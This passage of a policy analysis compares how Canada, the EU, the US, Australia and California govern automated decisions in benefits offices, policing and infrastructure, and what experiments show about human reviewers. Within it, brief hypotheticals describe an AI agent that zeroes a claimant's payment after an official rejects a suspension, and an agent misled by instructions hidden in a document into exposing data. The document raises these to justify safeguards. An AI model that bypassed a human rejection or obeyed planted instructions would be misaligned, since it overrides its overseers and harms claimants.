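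The Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for protections it can't confirm, but it can understate risk. A department that has never studied how long a wrong refusal affects people may receive a lower risk score than one that has found that the effects last for years. Giving unknown risks the highest score would be safer and would give departments a reason to investigate them.

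Some questions also leave room for judgment. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The form opened with seemingly subjective yes-or-no questions, including "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", and gave the department no space to elaborate. The government has since added more detailed questions and more room to explain impacts. Even so, *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the system that sorts applications for temporary visas to Canada, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the system's published assessment asked for a long answer. Outsiders can see the immigration department's answers but will often struggle to tell whether they are correct.

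Expert review could correct a score that is too lenient. The reviewers may come from universities, research groups, contractors or other government institutions, and the department must publish their findings or a summary. The 2024 draft would have them examine the assessment as well as the system. However, under the 2023 text, review is compulsory only from level II, and the department's own answers determine the level. A system wrongly placed at level I therefore does not have to be reviewed, even though a check would be most useful there.

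None of this proves that Canadian departments understate their scores, because proof would require comparing their answers with those of independent assessors for the same systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the government's public register of AI systems, notes more generally that the value of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how organizations carry them out. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed changing those incentives by requiring an assistant deputy minister to approve the assessment and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive, so that a named senior official would have to answer for a careless score.

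Some systems never receive a score. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute. Most systems that departments acquired before April 2020 and have not significantly changed are also exempt. The Government of Canada's guide on scope excludes calculations and plain legal criteria, so a program that works out overpayments from a fixed formula could not have to be assessed with the questionnaire, even if it raises thousands of debts. Excluding calculations makes sense if the danger lies in replacing human judgment, but less sense if it lies in what happens to the person, since a simple sum with the wrong income in it can produce a large debt.

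### Sorting by list

Legislators can also name the uses that need strict control, as the European Union's AI Act does in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This entry doesn't depend on a points score, so a benefits office can't avoid it by answering questions about its data more favourably.

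The rules for these systems do not apply yet. The EU had set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation.

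Even then, being on the list will not mean that an official must decide each case. The Act requires risk management, documentation and a design that allows human oversight, but it has no equivalent of Canada's rule at levels III and IV. An EU benefits office that wants to know whether software may refuse a claim on its own has to check other laws, including data protection law and national rules on discretion.

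Annex III puts granting a benefit and reclaiming one in the same entry, although their effects on people differ greatly. It also leaves out decisions that can matter just as much, such as revoking a market trader's licence, because a licence is not a public assistance benefit. Losing it may cost the trader their whole income. The Act covers only AI, so it does not apply to a program that refuses claims under fixed rules written entirely by people, however many people the program affects.

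A system that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption. Providers decide whether their own systems qualify, so the European scheme also involves self-assessment. Under the European Parliament's position on the Omnibus, they would still have to register exempt systems, such as ones that sort applications or prepare documents, but with less detail than before, according to EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act simplification position*. The European Commission has also released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These cover the role of human oversight and the treatment of interconnected systems, according to *Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification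 Of High-risk AI Systems* (2026), a note by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox.

The United States has used lists too. One of the most detailed for benefits is in the Department of Health and Human Services' *HHS Public Benefits and AI* (2024), which makes voluntary recommendations to the state and local governments that run federally funded programmes. It sorts uses of AI into three tiers. The top tier contains uses that the department presumes will affect people's rights or safety, such as deciding who is eligible or ending someone's benefits. It also includes tools that only recommend these decisions to a caseworker, so an agency can't move a system to a lower tier by requiring a caseworker to approve its decisions.

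The department's list also shows how hard it is to sort tasks by name. The top tier includes issuing notices, which puts a routine letter alongside the termination of benefits. The middle tier includes chatbots that answer the public's questions. The department recognises that a chatbot could lead eligible people to believe they do not qualify. Those people may never apply, and would then have no refusal to appeal against. The lowest tier, for uses unlikely to affect rights, includes summarising case files as a starting point for staff. Canada's directive requires a full assessment of such programs when they inform a decision on eligibility, which seems safer because a poor summary can settle a case. The American department adds that the real risk of any use depends on the circumstances.

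The plan rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 and on a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. In April 2025 the office replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact AI". As issued, M-25-21 applied the term to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It also listed uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact.

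The American definition thus begins with the effect on people and uses the list for support. The term "principal basis" is hard to apply. If an official signs a refusal that a program recommended, the agency could argue that the official's own reading of the file was the main reason for it. That argument is convincing only if officials read the files and sometimes disagree with the program's recommendation, and the agency would need override rates and review times to show this.

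### Using a list as a minimum

A list and a score fail in different ways, so a public body could use one to limit the other's errors. It could list the actions that always need a certain level of control, such as stopping a payment that someone lives on, and then use a score to decide whether to go beyond that minimum. Safeguards could reduce the other requirements but never take a listed action below its minimum. Under this rule, a human would still have made the final decision on listed actions in the benefits system with 95 points, however well the department had answered the other questions. The score would still be useful for the market trader's licence and other decisions that nobody thought to list.

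A list can also prohibit uses outright, which Canada's score cannot do. Even a system that scores all 169 points can operate if the Treasury Board approves it. The Secretariat's 2024 review therefore proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses. Its examples included police action against individuals based only on a predicted probability of crime, and live facial recognition to find people subject to a regulatory fine.

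Such a list would work best if it listed actions. Canada assesses systems and the EU classifies them by intended purpose, which suits a program that does one job. An agent in the benefits office might send a reminder, request a document and suspend a payment within an hour. A single level of control strict enough for suspensions would require officials to approve reminders too, while one suited to reminders would let the agent suspend payments unattended. The office could avoid both problems by assessing each action separately and giving the agent only the permissions that the assessment supports.

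## Prior approval of actions and of systems

An assessment might conclude that the benefits office's agent can send reminders alone but needs approval before it suspends a payment. An official could approve each suspension separately, or a senior manager could give the agent general permission to suspend payments once, before launch. For a few very intrusive powers, the law may require a public body to get a judge's approval first. These are all forms of prior approval, but they differ in what the approver sees and what happens if a request goes unanswered.

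| | Approval of each action | Approval of a whole system | Authorisation by an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The program, once it has prepared an action | The team that wants to use the program | The public body that wants to act |
| Who answers | An official, usually in the same office | A senior official, a committee or ministers | A court or an independent authority |
| What they see | One person's file and the proposed change | Test results, a risk assessment and planned safeguards | A written case for acting in particular circumstances |
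| After a refusal | Nothing happens, or the official corrects the proposal | The program stays off until the team improves it | The public body may not act |
| After no answer | The action waits, unless the design lets it go ahead | The program stays off | The public body waits, unless the law has an urgency exception |

If nobody reviews a proposed suspension, the claimant keeps getting paid, but if nobody reviews a proposed grant, an eligible claimant gets nothing. So the office could let an unanswered suspension lapse after two weeks, which would make the program check the facts again, and pass an unanswered grant to another official after two days. It should not let adverse actions go ahead by default, because a backlog would then stop people's payments.

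### Canada's rule for single actions

In its guide on agents, the Government of Canada tells departments to build in a review or confirmation step for individual actions that change the state of a system, such as sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating records. A department can leave the step out only if the expected impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible".

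An action can proceed without confirmation only if it meets both conditions. A pending note on a claim file probably does, since a caseworker can delete it and it affects nobody in the meantime. A suspension doesn't, because a missed payment can have a serious impact. Reminders are harder to classify. One text message has little impact but can't be unsent, so whether it needs confirmation depends on whether a second message is accepted as a remedy. The word "demonstrably" means a department should have some evidence of low impact, such as results from a trial, before it stops requiring confirmation.

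Under the rule, an official must confirm favourable actions such as grants as well as adverse ones such as refusals, because both change a record and neither has a low impact. Confirming grants protects public money but delays payments to eligible people.

Confirming actions also takes a lot of labour. If an agent prepares 3,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check, the checks take 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 14 officials. The guide tells departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, who will provide it and how they will deal with reviewers' fatigue. It says that risk may fall if an agent performs consistently over time, but gives no number of months or error rate at which a department could stop confirming.

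### Australia's guidance on agents

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) describes three ways for people to oversee an agent. With a human in the loop, someone approves sensitive actions in advance, "such as payments, entitlements, or mass notifications". With a human on the loop, someone watches the agent work and can pause or override it. With a human out of the loop, staff audit the agent periodically and check samples of what it has done.

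"Mass notifications" is a useful addition to the Canadian list because it covers actions that may need approval only at high volume. An agency might let an agent send one reminder unattended but require approval before it sends 40,000.

The DTA's requirements are looser than these examples suggest. Under the heading "agencies must", the DTA calls for a human in or on the loop, and for processes that let people intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. Approvals for high-impact tools appear in its design criteria under "agencies should". An agency could therefore meet the "must" requirements without anyone approving a suspension beforehand. Being able to intervene is a weaker check than having to approve, because the action goes ahead unless someone objects. If a program suspends 200 payments an hour, a supervisor watching a dashboard has 18 seconds to consider each one, and every payment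 stops unless the supervisor objects. The DTA also presents the whole addition as best-practice guidance.

One design criterion is that agencies should build safeguards into the agent's decision logic so that it can't bypass an approval. Older software usually stops when an official clicks "reject", but an agent may keep pursuing its goal. For example, an official might reject a suspension, and the agent, which still has instructions to prevent overpayments, might then set the claimant's weekly rate to zero. If only the "suspend" command needs approval, the agent has bypassed the approval step without breaking any rule it was given. The office should require approval for any change that lowers a payment, whichever command produces it.

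### Holding changes before they reach the record

Approval works only if the action does not take effect until the official agrees. For changes to records, an office can ensure this through write staging, which Safin and Balta recommend for systems that have no undo function. An official compares the old entry with the agent's draft and decides whether to commit the change. Until then, the payment system does not use the draft.

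Some record systems support drafts already. For the others, the office can build a separate holding area, though this slows the work down.

Staging a change doesn't guarantee that a person approves it. Safin and Balta note that staging works with or without a human checkpoint, so a timer or a second program could commit the change instead. An office that reports staging every change still has to explain who or what commits each one.

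Delay between a proposal and the final action creates another risk, because the file or the proposal itself may change in the meantime. Suppose the agent proposes on Monday to refuse a claim because a payslip is missing, the claimant uploads the payslip on Tuesday, and an official approves the refusal on Thursday. The office can prevent this by cancelling any proposal whose underlying file has changed. It should also tie the approval to the exact content the official saw, so that the agent can't edit a refusal letter after the official has agreed to it.

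Mistakes in letters and bank transfers are harder to correct than mistakes in records, because the office can hold letters and transfers in a queue but can't easily recall them once they are sent. For actions that nobody can fully undo, the Government of Canada suggests previews and human approval, and asks for a legal review of whether an agent should do the task at all.

An office can also restrict what the agent's tools accept, which Safin and Balta call tool fencing. The tool itself rejects a forbidden entry, whatever the model does. The benefits office could reserve the "reason for refusal" field for human entry and make the record system reject any refusal that leaves that field blank. The agent could still prepare the file, but an official would have to write the reason.

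### When harmless steps add up

Checking actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. The Canadian guide's drafting agent, for example, ended up closing people's cases. Drafting a reply has little impact, and an employee can delete the draft. Routing a case is also easy to reverse. A department might reasonably exempt both actions from confirmation, then discover that its ticketing software treats a case as resolved once both are done.

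Even with the restrictions the guide recommends, a later surge leads the agent to trigger some case closures. Employees reopen the affected cases quickly because they have already tested the procedure. The department needs a recovery plan because its restrictions don't cover every way a case could be closed.

A benefits office could create a similar chain without noticing. The agent requests a payslip and, if none arrives within 14 days, moves the claim to a list of incomplete files. An older program deletes the files on that list every night, so the claimant loses the claim although no one has refused it. The office should require approval before the step that causes the claimant's loss, which here is the deletion. To find that step, staff can follow a dummy claim through every connected system, including the old ones that nobody thinks of as part of the AI project.

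Approvals also need limits on volume. An official who confirms 300 suspensions one by one may find each plausible and never notice that they all rest on the same misread rule. If the agent can suspend no more than 20 payments a day, and a request for more triggers an alert, someone will look at the suspensions together. A cap also helps when no one approves individual actions. If an agent may send 500 letters a day, a faulty template reaches 500 people, rather than the whole caseload, before the cap stops it.

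Limits on permissions guard against a different failure, in which an agent follows instructions that someone has hidden in a document. In the Canadian guide's other case study, an agent that scans documents does this and exposes sensitive information. An official might not catch the problem, because a misled agent can still produce a normal-looking proposal. The guide limits what such an agent can do by giving it read-only access and a short list of actions, such as adding a tag or sending a document for review, with external sharing switched off by default.

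### Approving a system before use

A person who approves a whole system can see patterns that don't show up in single files. Suppose a team runs its program on 10,000 old claims and finds 300 errors, of which 200 affect seasonal workers. An official who confirms decisions one by one might see a few of those cases a month and never connect them. A manager with the test results can refuse to approve the program until the team fixes it.

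The team that wants the program usually starts the process. It tests the software, writes up the risks and asks someone more senior for permission to switch it on. In Canada, that person may be the head of the department or, for the highest impact level, the decision may go to a committee of ministers. Australia requires an earlier check for agents. The DTA bars agencies from going beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that their data, governance and security are fit for the agent's level of autonomy.

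But a one-off approval won't reveal errors that appear only in later claims, such as when a program that did well on last year's claims misreads a new kind of employment contract. The approval also goes out of date when the office changes the system. The Canadian guide tells departments to reassess an agent's risks and controls whenever its tools, data, permissions or scope change, or the relevant law changes. It also tells them to pause or reassign an agent when its accountable owner leaves, so that it doesn't keep working under that person's authority.

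An approval should name the version of the program, the actions it may take and the most it may do in a day. Otherwise a manager who approved a tool for drafting letters may find a year later that it can also stop payments, because each extension seemed too minor to need new approval.

### Permission from outside: live face recognition

An official who approves an action and a manager who approves a system usually work for the body that wants to use the system. Legislators sometimes want a more independent judgment, and Article 5 of the EU's AI Act requires one for live face recognition by the police.

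The Article starts with a ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only when a system identifies people at a distance without their active involvement, in real time, in a publicly accessible place and for law enforcement. Unlocking a phone with your face falls outside the ban because the phone only verifies that you are who you claim to be. Police can't avoid the ban by adding a short artificial delay.

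EU countries may pass laws that permit live identification for three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence on the Act's list that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

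A country that passes no such law keeps the full ban.

Where national law permits it, the police must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. They then need permission for each use. *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* requires a "reasoned request" to a court or an independent administrative authority, whose decision is binding. If the request is refused, the cameras may not start identifying people. *Recital 35* of the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's website, calls for an "express and specific" authorisation, so a general permit for the year would not be enough. The police must also limit the time, place and people that the use covers.

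In a justified emergency, the police can start the search before requesting authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this exception as extremely limited, for cases where obtaining permission beforehand is "effectively and objectively impossible". If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data. However, an officer may already have stopped and questioned someone in the street, and deleting the match doesn't undo that. A delayed decision also has a different effect in an emergency, because the search can continue while the authority considers the request.

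Even an authorised search can produce a wrong match, so the Act bars anyone from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. Two qualified people must confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. The authority has already approved the search, without knowing whom the camera would pick out, so these officers only have to check the match.

Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas argue in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that these safeguards are insufficient. The Act lists 16 kinds of offence, but countries define them differently, so the police could get permission in one country for a search that would be illegal in another. It is also unclear whom the police may look for when they are trying to prevent an attack and have no named suspect.

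Their most persuasive objection is that the rules are looser for recorded footage, even though searching it can be at least as intrusive as a live search because the police have more material and more time. The police may request authorisation up to 48 hours after searching a recording, without showing urgency, and they need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect. A police force that couldn't get permission to scan a demonstration live might still be able to search the recording the next day.

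The exceptions are now coming into use. According to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*, Sweden's parliament passed a law, due to take effect on 1 July 2026, that requires permission from outside the police and an impact assessment before the first use. Gräsberg (2026) reported in August, in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, that the technology would be in use in Malmö by the autumn. Italy has also started using it, McConvey (2026) reported on 1 October in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*.

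The reported examples for Sweden's urgency exception include a suspect who may be dangerous, commit more crimes or leave the country. Those are good reasons to hurry, but they don't show that the police couldn't reach a judge in time. If courts accept these reasons as enough, a large share of searches could begin without permission. Regular figures on how many searches start that way, and how many requests the authorities refuse, would show whether the outside check has much effect.

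### California's infrastructure bill

California considered a much broader approval rule. An early version of Senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 833, which CalMatters' *SB 833* reproduces, declared an intention to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure. A later version required human approval instead. If a state agency used AI to run or control access to infrastructure such as dams, power or water systems, a person would have had to monitor the AI in real time and approve "any plan or action" before it took effect.

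By July 2025 the bill had an exception. If an agency's oversight staff found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system, the agency would instead review the system's actions periodically, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). Some exception was necessary because a program that balances an electricity grid may have to act within seconds, and waiting for approval could cause a blackout.

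This exception was too broad, though. The agency's own staff would have decided whether it applied, and they would have had to consider only how much approval would disrupt the system, not the damage a wrong action could do. Approval is most disruptive where a program acts fastest, which is also where an error can spread furthest before a periodic review finds it. The bill could have required automatic limits in such cases, such as a limit on how far a program may open a dam's gates without human approval.

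The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) gives some idea of the cost. The state's Office of Emergency Services expected to spend about $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that, which would cover six full-time positions among other things. The Department of Technology, which would have provided the training, estimated $1.8 million and then $1.5 million. The total across all agencies might have reached tens of millions of dollars a year. The forestry and fire department already had people overseeing its AI tools but couldn't say what that cost.

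The Senate had passed the bill by 37 votes to none. The appropriations committee put it on its suspense file in August 2025 and held it on 13 August 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 833*, so the full Assembly has not voted on it. The action history doesn't record a reason, so it is unclear whether the cost was the reason.

### When approval is worth its cost

A public body can compare approval before an action with correction afterwards by using a simple test. Approval is the better choice when

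p × d × H > c

Here *p* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, and *d* is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches. *H* is the harm a wrong action does before later correction, including any harm that correction can't repair. *c* is the burden of reviewing one action, including the reviewer's time and the harm caused by delay.

In an invented example, an office's AI system proposes refusing 10,000 applications for a rent subsidy, and officials review each refusal before it is issued. If 5% of the proposed refusals are wrong and officials catch 40% of those errors, they stop 200 of the 500 wrong refusals. Each would have cost the applicant $2,000 in late fees, borrowing and other losses before an appeal succeeded, so approval prevents $400,000 of harm. Each review costs $15 in staff time and $5 in delay, or $200,000 in total. Approval therefore prevents more harm than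 it costs, but the office still issues 300 wrong refusals, and those applicants need a working appeal process.

The table gives the same calculation for one action at a time, with three others for comparison. These figures are also invented.

| Action | p | d | H | p × d × H | c | Approve first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a rent subsidy | 5% | 40% | $2,000 | $40 | $20 | Yes |
| Grant a rent subsidy | 5% | 40% | $300 | $6 | $45 | No |
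| Request a document | 5% | 40% | $10 | $0.20 | $4.75 | No |
| Change a rule that could cause 1,000 wrong refusals | 5% | 40% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

Reviewing subsidy grants has a greater drawback than reviewing refusals because it makes every eligible tenant wait for the money. The Canadian rule would require reviewers to confirm both, so an office that follows it may spend much of their time on grants, where review does the least good.

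The document request fails the test by a wide margin only if a needless request is harmless. Suppose the system refuses any claim without a reply by the deadline, and one needless request in five ends that way. *H* then rises from $10 to $410, the left side becomes $8.20, and requiring approval passes the test. It would still be better to have an official approve the resulting refusals instead, because there are fewer of them and they are what cause claimants to lose money.

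Faster correction can also make approval unnecessary. If the office phoned every refused applicant the next day and corrected errors within 48 hours, *H* might fall to $100. The left side would then be $2, well below the $20 cost of review, although the office would also have to count the cost of the calls.

The most uncertain number is usually *d*, which depends on how much time reviewers get. An official who signs each refusal after 63 seconds costs about 79 cents in wages at $45 an hour, so *c*, including the $5 for delay, falls to $5.79. But if that official catches only 2% of the errors, the left side falls to $2, making the cheaper review worse value than the careful one. Requiring approval for trivial actions can also lower *d*, because it leaves reviewers less time for serious ones.

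The designers of the mail-sorting system that Safin and Balta describe applied part of this reasoning when they dropped their checkpoint because errors had become rare. A low *p* is a good reason to drop a checkpoint if *H* is also low. If one misdirected item in a thousand contains someone's medical records, the average understates the harm in such cases, and the office should calculate them separately.

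Some harms, such as the loss of a home, can't sensibly be priced, and the test can't override a law that requires a human decision. The test can also give the wrong answer if the office counts only its own losses, because the office pays for the review while the applicant bears most of the harm. For a refused rent subsidy, counting only the $150 the office spends on handling an appeal reduces the left side from $40 to $3, and prior approval no longer looks worthwhile. Whoever sets the rule should therefore require *H* to include the applicant's losses.

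## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

An official who approves automated refusals protects applicants only if the official would notice a wrong refusal. The cost test for prior approval depended on this ability, and dual control relies on two people having it. Few offices have measured it, but researchers have tested it in experiments and in a few public agencies, with mostly discouraging results.

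### What oversight rules ask of people

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and sorts them by what they emphasise.

| What the policy emphasises | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits or safeguards for decisions based "solely" on automation | 20 | A token human role is enough to escape the rule |
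| Officials' discretion to depart from the output | 14 | People often reject good outputs and accept bad ones |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines the term, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

Much of his evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when the information available to them contradicts it. A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alert. Training reduces the tendency but doesn't remove it. Police in London who used live face recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

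Letting reviewers override a system doesn't ensure that they correct its errors, because they often override it in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently detained defendants whom the system had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In some studies, explaining a recommendation made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

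Green traces the difficulty to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An agency adopts software because it outperforms the staff at some task, then asks the same staff to spot its errors.

He also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making a faulty system look safe and by shifting blame from the people who chose it to the people who operate it. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about job seekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

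The argument is strongest for predictions. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, so a judge who doubts a risk score has little to check it against. Many errors in a benefits office are easier to check. If a program reads a payslip for $410 as $4,100, an official who opens the payslip will probably see the mistake. The evidence about judges therefore doesn't rule out officials catching errors of fact, provided they open the file. Review can also be worth doing even if it misses most errors. But Green is right that governments have assumed review works. None of the policies he surveyed required an agency to test, before launch, how well people and the algorithm performed together.

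### Making the agency prove that oversight works

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to publish a written justification before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision. Green would rule out some uses, including police face recognition, on the grounds that they violate basic rights no matter how accurate the software or how attentive the staff.

For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The algorithm could decide largely alone if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. Too much human involvement in these cases could make the decisions worse. People should decide without the algorithm if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unproven. In mixed cases, people would also decide without the algorithm unless research showed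 that it improved their decisions.

If people are to oversee the program, the agency would have to show that they can. It would test human oversight first with members of the public, because such trials are quick, and then with the officials who would use the program. After launch, it would keep tracking when officials override the program.

The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

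The trials would cost money, and a council could still approve a bad tool for political reasons. But the trials would show the council how often officials catch the system's errors. An agency that had to report that its officials caught three of 50 errors would struggle to argue that requiring their approval is a safeguard.

### What experiments found

An experiment with civil servants complicates Green's account. *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three studies in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants received predictions that other information should have made them doubt. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than an equivalent one from a human expert.

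The second study, with 904 participants, found the same. It also tested for selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about someone's group. Participants did this whether the advice came from software or an expert.

The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade.

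These results are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers measured automation bias by comparing how often officials followed advice from the algorithm and from an expert. An official who follows wrong advice equally often from both shows no automation bias on this measure, but still approves wrong decisions.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested more directly whether reviewers stop discrimination. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants had a generic system that discriminated, and others had one programmed to be fair. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. If they had recognised discriminatory advice and been willing to reject it, they would have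 followed the biased system less often.

The fair system reduced but didn't eliminate gender bias in the final choices, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), which belongs to the same research centre. Participants' own biases still affected their choices. In interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

In an earlier summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers had "largely ignored" the AI's advice. That is compatible with a 55% agreement rate, because someone choosing between two applicants without looking at the recommendation would still agree with it about half the time.

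In a University of Washington experiment, people's choices of job candidates mirrored the bias in AI recommendations, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the five candidates had equal credentials, and details such as names signalled their race. Testing participants' unconscious associations beforehand reduced the bias by only 13%.

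The most favourable recent figures come from a military setting. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook a problem when the system fails to flag it.

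### Why a high override rate can mislead

A useful reviewer overrides wrong outputs much more often than right ones. The total number of overrides doesn't show whether a reviewer does this. Suppose, as in the rent subsidy example, a system proposes 10,000 refusals and 500 of them are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong refusals overridden | 45% | 40% |
| Share of correct refusals overridden | 45% | 1% |
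| Eligible applicants rescued | 225 | 200 |
| Ineligible applicants granted a subsidy | 4,275 | 95 |
| Overall override rate | 45% | About 3% |

Reviewer A often disagrees with the system but can't tell a right refusal from a wrong one, so A's disagreements are close to random. Reviewer B seems to approve almost everything, but catches nearly as many errors as A and overturns far fewer correct decisions. Green notes that some European guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the process is really automated. An office that tried to reduce agreement for this reason could end up with more reviewers like A. The example also shows that the cost test is incomplete, because it counts the errors that reviewers catch but not the correct decisions that they overturn.

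### When staff noticed the errors

One of the better results from real work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a program scores how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years, and staff decide whether to investigate. For a time, a fault caused the program to display some wrong scores.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green accepts that staff overrode many of the errors.

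Unlike participants in most experiments, the county's staff had information from outside the program. They knew what the caller had reported and could compare the score with it. The county also told them that the score did not dictate the outcome. These facts don't prove why the staff did well, but they suggest that a reviewer needs evidence from outside the system and permission to act on it.

### Poland's clerks seldom changed the category

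In 2014, Poland began to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk at the labour office asked each person a set of questions and entered the answers into a computer, which calculated the profile. The profile determined what help the office could offer, and people with the third profile, whom the system rated furthest from getting a job, could receive very little.

*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks could change the computer's result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Clerks had little time, some worried about how their supervisors would react, and some assumed that the result was objective.

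The low override rate doesn't prove that the clerks missed errors, since most of the profiles might have been right. Clerks may also have exercised judgment without recording an override. One who expected a harsh result could record an ambiguous answer more generously, which would change the profile the computer produced.

Poland dropped the scheme in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of its legal basis. For five years, clerks had the legal power to correct the computer's output, but their working conditions gave them good reasons not to.

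### Australia's assessors could not change the result

Australia's aged-care assessors, by contrast, can't replace an algorithm's result even when they know it is wrong. They enter details of the older person's health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding for help at home, and another sets the person's priority in the queue.

Funding ranges from about A$10,700 a year at the lowest of eight levels to about A$78,100 at the highest, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A one-level mistake changes funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The tool combines 11 tests, each with its own error rate, and no published evidence shows that the results predict how much care people need.

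Under the department's guide of May 2025, assessors could accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025), but the department removed this option before the tool went live that November.

The legal position is confusing. An internal email released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) describes classification as a decision by an "assessment delegate", who must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules, so formally a person decides. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) said he had traced the ban on overriding the result to page 37 of a user guide. The guide cited a rule that doesn't mention overriding. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later took the view that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the result.

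Older people soon began to challenge their classifications. In *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, Liao counts 989 requests for review, while iTnews reported 834. The department received only 170 in all of 2024–25, under the old system.

| Outcome of review | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department kept the result | 92 |
| Department changed the result or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
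| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

These outcomes cover 541 of the 606 requests that the department had finalised by early June. The department either kept or changed the result in 224 of them, and it changed 59% of those. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, so 59% is not the tool's error rate. That rate is unknown because the Ombudsman's investigation didn't test whether the results were clinically correct. But 59% is too high for the department to attribute the complaints to disappointment alone.

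### The attempt to restore the assessors' judgment

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed an opposition bill, over the government's objections, to restore assessors' discretion. According to Liao, the bill would let qualified assessors change a result they judged clinically wrong, require decision notices to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and let anyone assessed since November 2025 ask for a reassessment if they thought the algorithm's result was wrong. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported that the minister, Sam Rae, promised the government's own form of oversight instead.

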